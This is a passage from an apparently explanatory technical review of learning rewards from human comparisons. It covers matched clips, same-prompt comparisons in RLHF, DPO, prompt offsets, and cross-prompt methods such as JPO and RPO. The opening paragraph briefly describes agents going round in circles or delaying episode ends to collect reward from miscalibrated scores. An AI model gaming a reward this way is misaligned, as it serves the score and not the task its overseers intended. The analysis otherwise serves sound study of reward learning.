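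This argument holds only if the network learns the scores exactly. If some of the best actions score slightly above 0, an agent may gain reward by going round in circles to repeat them, or by putting off the end of an episode. If they score below 0, it may hurry to finish. When Knox and colleagues shifted the learned scores so that the best action in every state scored exactly 0, the problem disappeared in 90 small simulated worlds. Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes to prevent the ending of an episode from giving away the goal, which probably also removed their agents' incentive to hurry or delay.

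### Clips too alike to rank

A shared start can also make a pair harder to judge. Two similar policies that begin in the same state often do nearly the same thing, so the expert has little basis for choosing between them. Wilson and colleagues saw this in the tasks with the car and the pole on a cart, where randomly chosen policies often produced runs that were hard to tell apart. In the car task, the software learned only as much from more than 500 random questions as from 50 well-chosen ones.

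One of their remedies was to take two policies that fitted the answers so far, run them from the same state, and ask the expert to compare the runs only if they differed enough. The 50 well-chosen questions came from a more selective method, which predicted how much each possible question would change the software's estimates. This method needed about ten times as much computation.

The same problem arises when predictions replace the reset. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict the results of a simulated robot's actions. From whatever state the robot is in, the network can play out many possible sequences of actions, and a person can compare two of them without the robot performing either. The software improves these sequences in rounds, and by the last round they look much the same.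 Comparisons between overly similar sequences would give unreliable answers, so Liu and colleagues kept some from every round.

In a simple maze, their agent, which used a prediction network, reached the goal every time after 30 training runs, while an existing method without such a network needed 200. But training the network had first taken 1,000 runs, compared with 150 preliminary runs for the existing method, so their agent needed fewer runs in total only if several users could share the same network. A program that made no mistakes supplied all the preferences and skipped pairs that were too close in reward.

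*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lets the judge skip the harder of two comparisons. Its "distinguishability query" presents two pairs of clips at once. The judge says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then which clip in that pair is better. The skipped pair still provides some information. If A and B are easier to tell apart than C and D, the gap in quality between A and B is probably larger, which ordinary comparisons would reveal only after many answers.

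A workshop version of *Comparing Comparisons* reports that the experiments show potential for faster learning from less data and for a friendlier task for judges. The weak point is the inference that a pair that is easier to compare is further apart in quality. Shubatt and Yang argue that people also find a pair easier to compare when the options resemble each other more and the difference in value stays the same. A judge may therefore choose a pair as the easier one because its clips share a start and differ in one obvious way.

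*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoids comparisons between similar clips by putting them in the same group. The software clusters clips by how the robot moves and displays the clusters as a wheel. The user picks two groups, watches them side by side, and says which is better. The software turns this choice into enough pairs for every clip to appear at least once, so comparing a group of eight with a group of five yields eight preferences. Using every possible pair, which would be 40 in this example, often left the agent stuck with mediocre behaviour.

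The researchers first tested the idea with simulated users on six tasks. Agents trained through the interactive version scored 69% higher on average than agents trained on ordinary pairs. That figure overstates the interface's benefit, because the simulated users chose which groups to compare by looking at their true rewards. Much of the benefit also came from each judgement yielding more preferences. When every method got the same number of preferences, the interactive version's lead over ordinary pairs was no longer statistically significant, and a version where the software chose the groups did worse than ordinary pairs.

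Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning then used both interfaces for 21 minutes each to teach a one-legged robot to hop. With groups they gave 87% more preferences, and 10.8% of those were wrong, compared with 12.8% with pairs. Seven of the ten trained a better robot with groups, though the sample was too small to show that groups produce better robots in general. Participants also found the group interface harder to use, and one described it as more mentally demanding.

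Grouping may make the problem of lucky starts worse. Clusters based on movement can easily put all the robots that began their clips on the floor in one group and all those that began upright in another. With a single judgement, a user would then credit a whole group for where its robots started. Kompatscher and colleagues give a similar warning that if users only ever say standing is better than lying down, the robot learns to stand still and never walks.

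## Two answers to the same prompt

Language models made matched pairs easy to produce. Giving a robot the same starting point twice requires resetting a physical scene or a simulator, but a chatbot starts from the prompt and any conversation before it, and software can send that same text to the model twice. The model picks its words partly at random, so it usually writes two different answers, and a person can read the prompt once and compare them.

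### How the early systems collected comparisons

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of four texts that a model had written from the same starting text. In an earlier version, labellers scored texts from 1 to 10, but two good labellers often used the scale differently, so the researchers had to convert one person's scores to match another's.

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked labellers to choose between two summaries of the same Reddit post. The summaries came from several versions of their model, from simpler systems and from the people who had written the posts. The researchers gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking whether their choices matched the researchers' own. They collected about 65,000 comparisons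 and used them to train a model whose summaries people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, created InstructGPT by applying the method to a much wider range of requests, such as writing stories, answering questions and brainstorming. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. Ranking saves effort because K answers give K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. But these comparisons overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them all together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted the training examples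 too closely to do well on new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

| Study | Who chose | Agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, best of four summaries | Two labellers | 46% | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, better of two summaries | A labeller and a researcher | 77% | 50% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, better of two summaries | Two researchers | 73% | 50% |
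| Ouyang and colleagues, answers to varied requests | Two labellers who supplied training data | 73% | 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, answers to varied requests | Two labellers who did not | 77% | 50% |

An agreement rate of 73% is better than it sounds, because two people would agree that often if every pair were equally hard and each person had an 84% chance of picking the more popular answer. Still, people disagree about roughly a quarter of pairs even when both answers respond to the same prompt. These figures don't show how much the shared prompt helped, because they come without comparable figures for answers to different prompts.

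### What developers do now

Most developers still collect comparisons of answers to the same prompt. According to Lambert, the most common format asks people how much better one answer is, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some chat applications also show users two answers and record which one they pick. A small contract for human preference data costs around $500,000, and many teams use judgements from another AI model instead. Outsiders know little about the details, and as of 2026 Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released all their human preference data and explained how they collected it.

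Software can label some pairs without a judge. In mathematics, for example, it can label a correct answer as better than an incorrect one. Lambert also describes asking a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then asking again without that condition. Software then presents both poems as answers to the stricter request. Although the poems came from different prompts, they work as a matched pair because the reward model scores both against the same prompt.

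*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how the chip company NVIDIA collected human preferences. Three to five people usually judged each pair. They first marked both answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, then said which was better and by how much. They could not declare a tie, but they could answer "Neither response is valid" if both were too bad to compare. In 45.5% of the pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness mark, people still consistently preferred one of them, so the comparisons showed differences that the marks did not.

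The researchers then removed pairs on which people disagreed widely and pairs whose average preference was about zero. This raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of that rise is an automatic result of removing the pairs with wide disagreement.

As of 2026, some developers also compare answers during reinforcement learning. The model being trained writes a group of answers to one prompt, and another language model judges them in pairs. An answer's reward depends on how well it does against the rest of the group. NVIDIA used this method for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). For every pair in the group, its judge reads the conversation and both answers, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each, then scores and ranks them.

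Judging every pair gets expensive quickly. *IRPM* (2026) notes that the cost grows with the square of the number of answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes both the full method and a cheaper one, which compares every answer with a single "pivot" answer. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, go further and give each answer one random partner. For a group of 16 answers, the costs are:

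| Method | Pairs | Judgements, with each pair judged in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 120 | 240 |
| Every answer against one pivot | 15 | 30 |
| One random partner each | 8 | 16 |

The judge sees each pair in both orders because AI judges can favour an answer because of its position. Wang and colleagues found that their human judges chose the second answer only 5 percentage points more often than the first, and cite earlier research that put the bias of GPT-4 and Claude as judges at 25% to 75%. Cao and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders. Otherwise they treat the pair as a tie and leave it out, so the model learns nothing in that round from a prompt that produces only ties. They report that small role-playing models trained this way did better than models trained on a separate score for each answer, though their method also rewarded variety.

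### The prompt offset

Same-prompt comparisons show which answer to a prompt is better. They do not show how good the answers to one prompt are compared with the answers to another. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x, and add some number c(x) to the score of every answer to that prompt. The difference between two answers' scores, which is all that the Bradley-Terry model uses, becomes

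$$[r(x,A) + c(x)] - [r(x,B) + c(x)] = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

The added number cancels, so every predicted preference and the loss stay the same. This number is the prompt offset, and it can differ from prompt to prompt.

Suppose people have compared two answers to each of two prompts, and 73% preferred the better answer each time. Both of these sets of scores fit the data perfectly:

| | Answers to prompt 1 | Answers to prompt 2 | Better answer wins, within each prompt | Best answer to prompt 2 beats best answer to prompt 1 |
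|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 2 and 1 | 7 and 6 | 73% | 99.3% |
| Second set | 2 and 1 | −3 and −4 | 73% | 0.7% |

In the first set, both answers to prompt 2 are far better than any answer to prompt 1, while in the second, both are far worse. Same-prompt comparisons can't establish which set is right, no matter how many are collected.

Comparisons never fix the zero point of the scale, and when they are only between answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that answers written by labellers averaged 0, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with human-written summaries. Each shift added the same number to every score, so it could not correct separate offsets for thousands of prompts. This was less of a problem for Christiano and colleagues, because they compared Atari clips that began in different states,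 which linked the scores of those states.

A trained network still gives every prompt some offset, and that offset can be reasonable. If the network learns from many prompts that a factual error lowers an answer's score by about 3 points, it may well score every answer low on a prompt where they all contain errors. But when the offset is wrong, same-prompt comparisons cannot correct it.

### The same cancellation in direct preference optimisation

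Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. This works only because the prompt offset cancels when both answers share a prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* and found that it matched or beat the usual method on tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The usual method looks for a model that earns high rewards without drifting too far from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability, and β for the strength of the penalty on drifting. The best possible model is then

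$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Finding Z(x) means summing over every answer the model could write, which takes too much computation in practice. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

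Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

If answers A and B share a prompt, β ln Z(x) appears in both scores and drops out of the difference between them:

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}$$

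Software can calculate everything on the right, so it can adjust the language model directly until these differences predict people's choices.

The scores from the two-prompt example show what happens to the offset. Suppose each prompt has only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and β is 1.

| Scores | ln Z(x) | Best model's probabilities | Scores minus ln Z(x) |
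|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1.62 | 73% and 27% | 0.38 and −0.62 |
| 7 and 6 | 6.62 | 73% and 27% | 0.38 and −0.62 |
| −3 and −4 | −3.38 | 73% and 27% | 0.38 and −0.62 |

Adding 5 to both scores adds 5 to ln Z(x), and the best model does not change.

If A answers prompt x₁ and B answers prompt x₂, the difference between their rewards includes an extra term, β[ln Z(x₁) − ln Z(x₂)], which is hard to compute. Standard DPO therefore requires both answers to share a prompt, but a separately trained reward model does not, because its loss depends only on the two scores.

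### When the offset matters

The offset is harmless when choosing among answers to the same prompt. If software generates 16 answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, adding 5 to all 16 scores doesn't change which answer it shows. The offset is also usually harmless in reinforcement learning, because the user picks the prompt and the model cannot get a higher reward by switching to an easier one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by an offset for each prompt have the same best model. Methods that compare a group of answers to the same prompt, and subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward, remove the offset.

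The difference between the two sets of scores in the two-prompt example matters when one quality threshold has to work for all prompts. A customer-service chatbot, for example, might send any answer scoring above 0 straight to the customer and pass the rest to staff. Both answers to prompt 2 would then go to the customer under the first set of scores and to staff under the second, even though the two sets fit people's choices equally well.

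Deciding which requests to decline can raise the same problem. If a system declines whenever its best attempt scores below a fixed cutoff, its decisions depend on the offset. A refusal is also an answer, though, so people can compare it with an attempt at the same prompt, and the offset then cancels.

Whether the offset affects how a system should divide its effort among prompts depends on the aim. Suppose there is time to improve the answer to only one of two prompts. If the aim is to get the larger gain, the offset doesn't matter, because going from 2 to 3 and going from 7 to 8 are both gains of 1 point. But if the aim is to fix the worse answer, the system needs information about the levels. Even comparing gains assumes that a point is worth the same on every prompt, but a 1-point gap means only that 73% of people prefer one answer. People might agree that strongly about two jokes and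 less strongly about two pieces of medical advice, even though much more is at stake in the advice.

Judging answers separately can supply the missing levels. The 1-to-5 marks that Wang and colleagues collected put answers to different prompts on one scale, however roughly. A judgement of "Neither response is valid" also places both answers below some minimum, but the researchers left these judgements out of the comparison data. They found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness marks was 93.0% accurate on RewardBench, a standard test, against 92.7% for the best one trained only on comparisons. A model trained on marks and then on comparisons reached 93.7%, or 94.1% after a further adjustment. But RewardBench only tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, so a model with wildly wrong offsets could still get a perfect score.

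### What unlimited comparisons cannot recover

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that same-prompt comparisons can lead to a much worse model than the best one available, even with unlimited data and a judge who never makes a mistake. This is because even a perfect judge reveals only the order of the answers, not how much better one is than another.

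In this setup, a language model is a fixed collection of strategies for answering, called circuits. Further training cannot add strategies and can only change which ones the model uses for which prompts. The model cannot tell all prompts apart, so it must treat many of them alike. Given any prompt and the answers that any two strategies produce, the judge says which answer is more useful.

A small example, adapted from theirs with invented numbers, shows the difficulty. A model has three strategies and faces three questions that it cannot tell apart, so it has to choose one strategy for all of them. The numbers give the usefulness of each answer:

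| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful, if it is nearly as good as the winner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Careful, if it is barely better than the loser | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The careful strategy comes second on every question in both cases, so the judge gives the same answers in both. Yet the careful strategy is the best in one case and the worst in the other. Standard RLHF would choose the quick strategy, which wins four of its six comparisons, while the careful one wins three.

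The theorem extends this to every pretrained model and every training method that relies only on such comparisons. In each case, some set of usefulness values fits all the judge's answers but makes the best available model more useful on average than the trained one, by a factor of at least order √m, where m is the number of strategies. With 100 strategies, √m is 10, but the theorem leaves out a constant, so the loss need not be tenfold. The result also assumes that there are far more possible prompts than strategies or kinds of prompt that the model can tell apart.

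The theorem applies directly to same-prompt data, since its judge only compares answers to the same prompt. The loss comes from not knowing the gaps, not from the prompt offset. The result holds even if the usefulness of all the strategies adds up to 1 on every prompt, which leaves no room for an unknown offset.

Real judges disagree, and the Bradley-Terry model estimates the gaps between answers from how much they disagree. Zhao and colleagues accept that earlier research found good results possible under this assumption, but they object that nobody can check how disagreement relates to usefulness. They also prove a second theorem for a version in which judges prefer A to B with probability u(A)/(u(A) + u(B)), where u is usefulness. The loss can then be even larger, of the order of m.

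In this version, the offset does cause harm. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with ln u as the score, so adding an offset to the scores multiplies every u on that prompt by the same number. People prefer the better answer 90% of the time whether the two answers are worth 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.09 and 0.01. Suppose a model has to use either strategy A or strategy B on both of two prompts. A wins 0.9 to 0.1 on the first and loses 0.01 to 0.09 on the second, so A is better overall, by 0.91 to 0.19. If the first prompt had the smaller values instead, B would be better by the same margin, but people's choices would look the same. The offset can therefore affect training when a model cannot treat each prompt separately and an answer's usefulness is not the same as its score.

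It is unclear how often real training comes close to these worst cases. Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence from 50 reasoning and mathematics questions, each with two correct answers, one direct and one that backtracked to check or correct earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human judge, chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. This is reasonable when both answers are correct, but a model trained on many such choices may stop backtracking on questions where backtracking would have caught a mistake. Zhao and colleagues did not train a model to test this. In mathematics, developers can avoid the problem by checking answers automatically, but this is harder for research reports or travel plans.

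A few absolute scores could make up for much of the information missing from comparisons. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory in which the number of scores needed grows only as the square of the logarithm of m, but it applies to elections with a single winner, not to a model that can use different strategies for different prompts. They also suggest asking judges how strongly they prefer an answer. Wang and colleagues did this, and weighting each comparison by that strength raised their reward model's accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%. Neither theorem covers comparisons between answers to different prompts, which would give some information about the offset.

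## Answers to different prompts compared directly

People can compare answers to different prompts. A shopper, for example, may trust a careful review of a camera more than a vague review of a film. Such comparisons would supply some of the information about levels that same-prompt comparisons lack. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no theoretical reason to avoid them, because the Bradley-Terry model needs only two scores and its traditional uses include random matches between players. They also argue that random cross-prompt pairs should produce better labels than random same-prompt pairs.

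### Why different prompts might mean fewer mistakes

Their argument starts from a rule about errors. Write r₁ and r₂ for the true scores of two answers. The chance that an annotator picks the better one is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \xi(|r_1 - r_2|)$$

where ξ is a curve that starts at ½ or above and rises towards 1 as the gap grows. The Bradley-Terry model is one example. Under this rule, annotators make fewer mistakes when the answers are further apart in quality. Two answers that one model writes to the same prompt are often about equally good, but models answer some prompts much better than others, so drawing the answers from different prompts tends to widen the gap.

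Sun and colleagues prove this for a broad class of cases. They assume that the scores of answers to any prompt follow the same symmetric, single-peaked curve, although its centre and width can vary from prompt to prompt. They also assume that each extra point of gap helps the annotator less than the one before. The proof has two parts:

- **Different centres.** If one prompt gets better answers on average than another, the difference between the averages raises the annotator's expected accuracy.
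- **Different widths.** If scores have a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 3 on the other, same-prompt gaps have standard deviations of 1.41 and 4.24, which average 2.83. The cross-prompt gap has a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or 3.16. It is never smaller than the same-prompt average.

For a hypothetical example of how large the effect could be, suppose scores on each prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average score is also normally distributed across prompts, and the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model.

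| Pair | Standard deviation of the gap | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 1.41 | 73% |
| Different prompts, averages vary with a standard deviation of 1 | 2.00 | 78% |
| Different prompts, averages vary with a standard deviation of 2 | 3.16 | 84% |

(Sun and colleagues print 67.5% for the first case, but their formula gives 72.5%.)

Fewer mistakes do not always mean more learning, though. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, point out that a match between a world chess champion and a beginner reveals little about how good either of them is. They measure what a comparison teaches by its Fisher information, a standard statistical measure of how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity. In the simplest case, a reward model has to learn the weight of one feature, such as how many of the user's questions an answer deals with. If two answers differ by d on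 that feature and the better one wins with probability p, the information is d²p(1 − p). With a true weight of 1 point per question, this gives:

| Difference in questions dealt with | Better answer wins | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |

Wider gaps between answers help only up to a point, so cross-prompt pairs should be most useful when same-prompt answers are nearly alike and least useful when they already differ a lot.

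### Tests with simulated annotators

Sun and colleagues tested their idea on answers from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra training on example answers from GPT-4. The prompts came from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness. For each setting in the main test, the researchers trained reward models on 40,000 labelled pairs of answers, either to the same prompt or to different prompts.

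The researchers tested each reward model by having it choose the best of 500 answers to each new prompt and measuring how good its choices were. The models trained on cross-prompt pairs chose better answers, and they also did so on two further datasets. All 500 answers respond to the same prompt, so knowing which prompts get better answers cannot help. The cross-prompt labels must have taught the reward models something about what makes one answer better than another to the same prompt.

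A second experiment varied how much the same-prompt answers differed. The researchers scored ten answers to each prompt, then kept either the middle two or the best and worst. With the middle two, same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a lot. With the best and worst, the advantage of cross-prompt comparisons mostly disappeared, though they did no obvious harm.

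Nobody could set up either condition in practice without already having a reward model. But Sun and colleagues report that randomly chosen pairs had about the same average gap as the middle pairs, which would make the middle-pair condition the realistic one. This may overstate the similarity. If scores follow a bell curve, the middle two of ten answers are about 0.25 standard deviations apart on average, a random pair 1.13, and the best and worst 3.08. The average gap for random pairs would still be closer to that of the middle pairs than to that of the extremes.

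The 2025 follow-up by the same three researchers compared eight methods of choosing which pairs to label. Cross-prompt pairs made labelling more efficient in most cases. The method that benefited most from them selects pairs that the current reward model scores almost equally, so it favours small gaps. Larger gaps are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Answers to different prompts also differ in more ways, so the reward model learns from more varied examples.

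### What the simulated annotators leave out

In both papers, other reward models annotated these pairs instead of people, and the researchers treated their scores as the truth. Software turned the scores into labels and added mistakes according to the error rule, which by design made mistakes less frequent on wider gaps.

The rule considers only the score gap between two answers, not how dissimilar they are. A person comparing summaries of two different posts has to read both posts, decide how good a summary each allows, and then compare the results. The rule assumes this is no harder than comparing two summaries of one post with the same score gap. Tversky and Russo's results with rectangles cast doubt on that assumption. When the shapes differed, correct answers fell from 85% to 67%, which on the logistic curve is equivalent to dividing the gap by 2.45.

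If different prompts made judging harder to the same degree, the 78% in the first table would fall to about 65% and the 84% to about 71%, both below the 73% for same-prompt pairs. If the averages have a standard deviation of 1, cross-prompt labels are more accurate only when changing the prompt divides the effective gap by less than 1.41. For a standard deviation of 2, the limit is 2.24. Nobody knows whether the divisor for real prompts is below these limits, and rectangles are a poor guide to chatbot answers. The theorem can't be used to settle this, because it assumes that the divisor is 1.

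A second problem is that the annotators' scores may not be comparable across prompts. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work for the annotators but don't explain how the annotators were trained. If they were trained only on same-prompt comparisons, no human judgement tested the prompt offsets (the constants that such comparisons cannot detect). For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

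An annotator with arbitrary offsets would still look reliable. Two annotators using the two sets of scores from the earlier two-prompt example would almost always disagree about which prompt's best answer was better. At most one could be right, even though each would be highly consistent. Larger offsets would also widen the gaps between scores, so under the error rule these annotators would make fewer mistakes.

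This does not undermine the best-of-500 results, since offsets cancel when all the answers share a prompt. The results show that cross-prompt labels can train a good reward model if the labels are consistent enough, but not whether people can supply such labels.

### When people make the comparison

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, asked people to compare answers to different prompts as well as answers to the same prompt. The answers were summaries of Reddit posts and responses from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, made 2,000 comparisons, with two people assigned to each. When the prompts differed, workers chose the answer that dealt better with its own prompt. They could also call the two answers equal. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that the paper calls ChatGPT, also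 judged both kinds of pairs.

| Task | Who agreed | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Two people | 69% | 62% |
| Summaries | A person and ChatGPT | 63% | 60% |
| Dialogue | Two people | 70.1% | 68.8% |
| Dialogue | A person and ChatGPT | 72% | 71% |

Agreement was lower for different prompts in every row of the paper's table, but usually not by much. The paper's text gives an average of 68% agreement between people for different prompts, compared with 69.5% for the same prompt. The 68% does not match the table, where the figures of 62% and 68.8% average 65.4%, so the drop is about 4 points.

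If the 2,000 comparisons were divided equally between the two tasks and the two kinds of pair, the 7-point drop for summaries would be a little over twice its standard error. The 1.3-point drop for dialogue could easily be chance. The larger drop for summaries is odd, since every summary pair involves the same job. It may be because comparing summaries across prompts requires reading two full posts instead of one.

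Two people could also agree without judging accurately, for example because both find one question more interesting or because one question was easier to answer well. Still, these figures are evidence against the concern that people cannot make such comparisons at all.

Bansal and colleagues then looked at pairs in which both answers had won their earlier same-prompt comparison, or both had lost. Same-prompt labels cannot rank two winners or two losers from different prompts, but annotators had a clear preference in 71% of these cases and called the rest ties. In one example, a user asks why a dog without fleas keeps scratching, and the losing answer suggests that the dog has dry skin and needs a bath. Another user asks for a chili recipe, and the losing answer is that the model has no experience of cooking. Annotators preferred the advice about the bath because it answered the question.

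When one answer had won its earlier comparison and the other had lost, annotators preferred the earlier winner only 52% of the time. They preferred the loser 19% of the time and called about 28% ties. This surprised Bansal and colleagues, who concluded that preferences depend on the context of the comparison. At least some of the result has a simpler explanation. Even annotators with stable standards would sometimes prefer the loser, because the winner may have beaten a terrible answer to its own prompt while the loser may have narrowly lost to an excellent one.

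### Training on joint comparisons

Ordinary DPO cannot use these judgements, because the term it leaves out cancels only when both answers share a prompt. Bansal and colleagues therefore developed joint preference optimisation, or JPO. Suppose the annotator prefers answer A to prompt x₁ over answer B to prompt x₂. The loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(x_1, A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_1, A)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(x_2, B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_2, B)}\right)$$

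where σ is the logistic curve and π(x, A) is the probability that the model would write both the prompt and the answer. In effect, JPO is DPO with the prompt treated as part of the answer. A single constant then covers all prompts and answers, and it cancels for any pair.

The probability of writing a prompt and its answer is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the answer given the prompt. If the two prompts are the same, their probabilities cancel and JPO becomes DPO. If they differ, the prompt probabilities stay in the loss. Training can then reduce the loss by making the preferred answer's prompt, x₁, more likely and the rejected answer's prompt, x₂, less likely, without improving the answer to either, which doesn't help a user who has already typed the prompt.

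In tests, the method worked well anyway. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B and counted how often ChatGPT preferred its answers to the reference answers in the dataset:

| Training method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers only | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue, but it also had about twice as much data because it trained on both same-prompt and cross-prompt comparisons. When JPO was trained on an equal mixture of the two, with the total matched to the size of DPO's dataset, it scored 71.9% on summaries, so most of the advantage remained. Training on cross-prompt comparisons alone gave 71.7%.

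JPO has less of an advantage over KTO. KTO does not need matched pairs either, because it learns from answers individually labelled good or bad, and it came within 1.5 points of JPO on summaries.

ChatGPT supplied both the training labels and the final judgments. The gains therefore show that JPO trained Mistral to write responses that ChatGPT is more likely to choose, which people may or may not prefer. The human comparisons were used only to study agreement, not for training.

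Bansal and colleagues also describe a kind of pair for which the method may fail. One user asks how to cook fried rice, and another asks how to steal a neighbour's wifi. An annotator comparing a decent recipe with a polite refusal, each the right kind of response to its request, has to decide whether being helpful matters more than being harmless, and different annotators may decide differently. The label would then reflect that priority more than it reflects either answer. The researchers suggest using the similarity of the prompts to choose which pairs to compare.

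### Weighting pairs by the similarity of their prompts

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, had already built a training method around similarity. It uses ordinary same-prompt labels and collects no cross-prompt judgements. Within each batch, it pairs every preferred answer with every rejected answer and assumes that the preferred one is better. A batch of 8 prompts gives 64 pairs, only 8 of which contain two answers to the same prompt.

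Pairs with similar prompts count for more. A separate model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and software calculates a distance d between the lists. The weight of the pair formed by preferred answer i and rejected answer j is

$$\omega_{ij} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_{ik}/\tau}}$$

where τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, and the weights for each preferred answer add up to 1. The paper's example of two related prompts is "Explain the concept of photosynthesis" and "Describe the importance of sunlight in plant growth". Suppose they are 0.3 apart, a request for a chili recipe is 0.9 away from the first, and τ is 0.5. A good explanation of photosynthesis would then have a weight of 58% against a bad answer to the same prompt, 32% against a bad answer about sunlight, and 10% against a bad chili recipe.

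Yin and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data with several kinds of weighting. GPT-4 then compared its answers with the preferred answers in the dataset:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO, same-prompt pairs only | 72.26% |
| All pairs weighted equally | 68.36% |
| 80% of the weight on the same-prompt pair, the rest shared equally | 69.92% |
| Weighted by similarity, after separating and shuffling the original pairs | 75.00% |
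| Weighted by similarity, with the original pairs kept together | 78.52% |

Adding cross-prompt pairs made the model better than DPO when the pairs were weighted by similarity, but worse when they were added indiscriminately. Keeping the original pairs together also helped, so matched comparisons were still valuable. The advantage over DPO was much smaller on summaries, at 50.00% against 48.83%. With the smaller Llama 2 7B, the shuffled version scored 61.33% on dialogue, below DPO's 63.67%.

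The method's gains may not come from similarity alone, because the weight multiplies the score difference inside the loss and so also changes how strongly training pushes on each pair. The method also leaves out the difference in ln Z(x) between the two prompts, the term that cancels in DPO. Yin and colleagues reason that similar prompts should have similar values of ln Z(x), while the low weight on dissimilar pairs limits the error. This only partly solves the problem. If the omitted difference is 5 points, a weight of 10% still leaves an error of 0.5 points, almost as much as the 0.58 points that a real 1-point difference contributes at a weight of 58%. Yin and colleagues list the assumption of a constant Z(x) among the method's limitations. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) adapts the method to models that generate images.

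Equal weighting did poorly for Yin and colleagues, while Sun and colleagues found that random cross-prompt pairs beat same-prompt ones, but the two studies obtained their preferences differently. Sun and colleagues had annotators score both answers in every pair, whereas Yin and colleagues assumed that any preferred answer beats any rejected one. In the comparisons that Bansal and colleagues collected, annotators agreed with that assumption only 52% of the time. It does not always ruin training, since Bansal and colleagues relied on it in a further test on AlpacaEval 2, a set of varied instructions, and JPO still beat DPO by 1.8 points. Still, the failure of equal weighting is mainly a reason not to guess cross-prompt preferences from old labels, and is much weaker evidence against asking annotators for them.

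## A household assistant in a simulated 3D world

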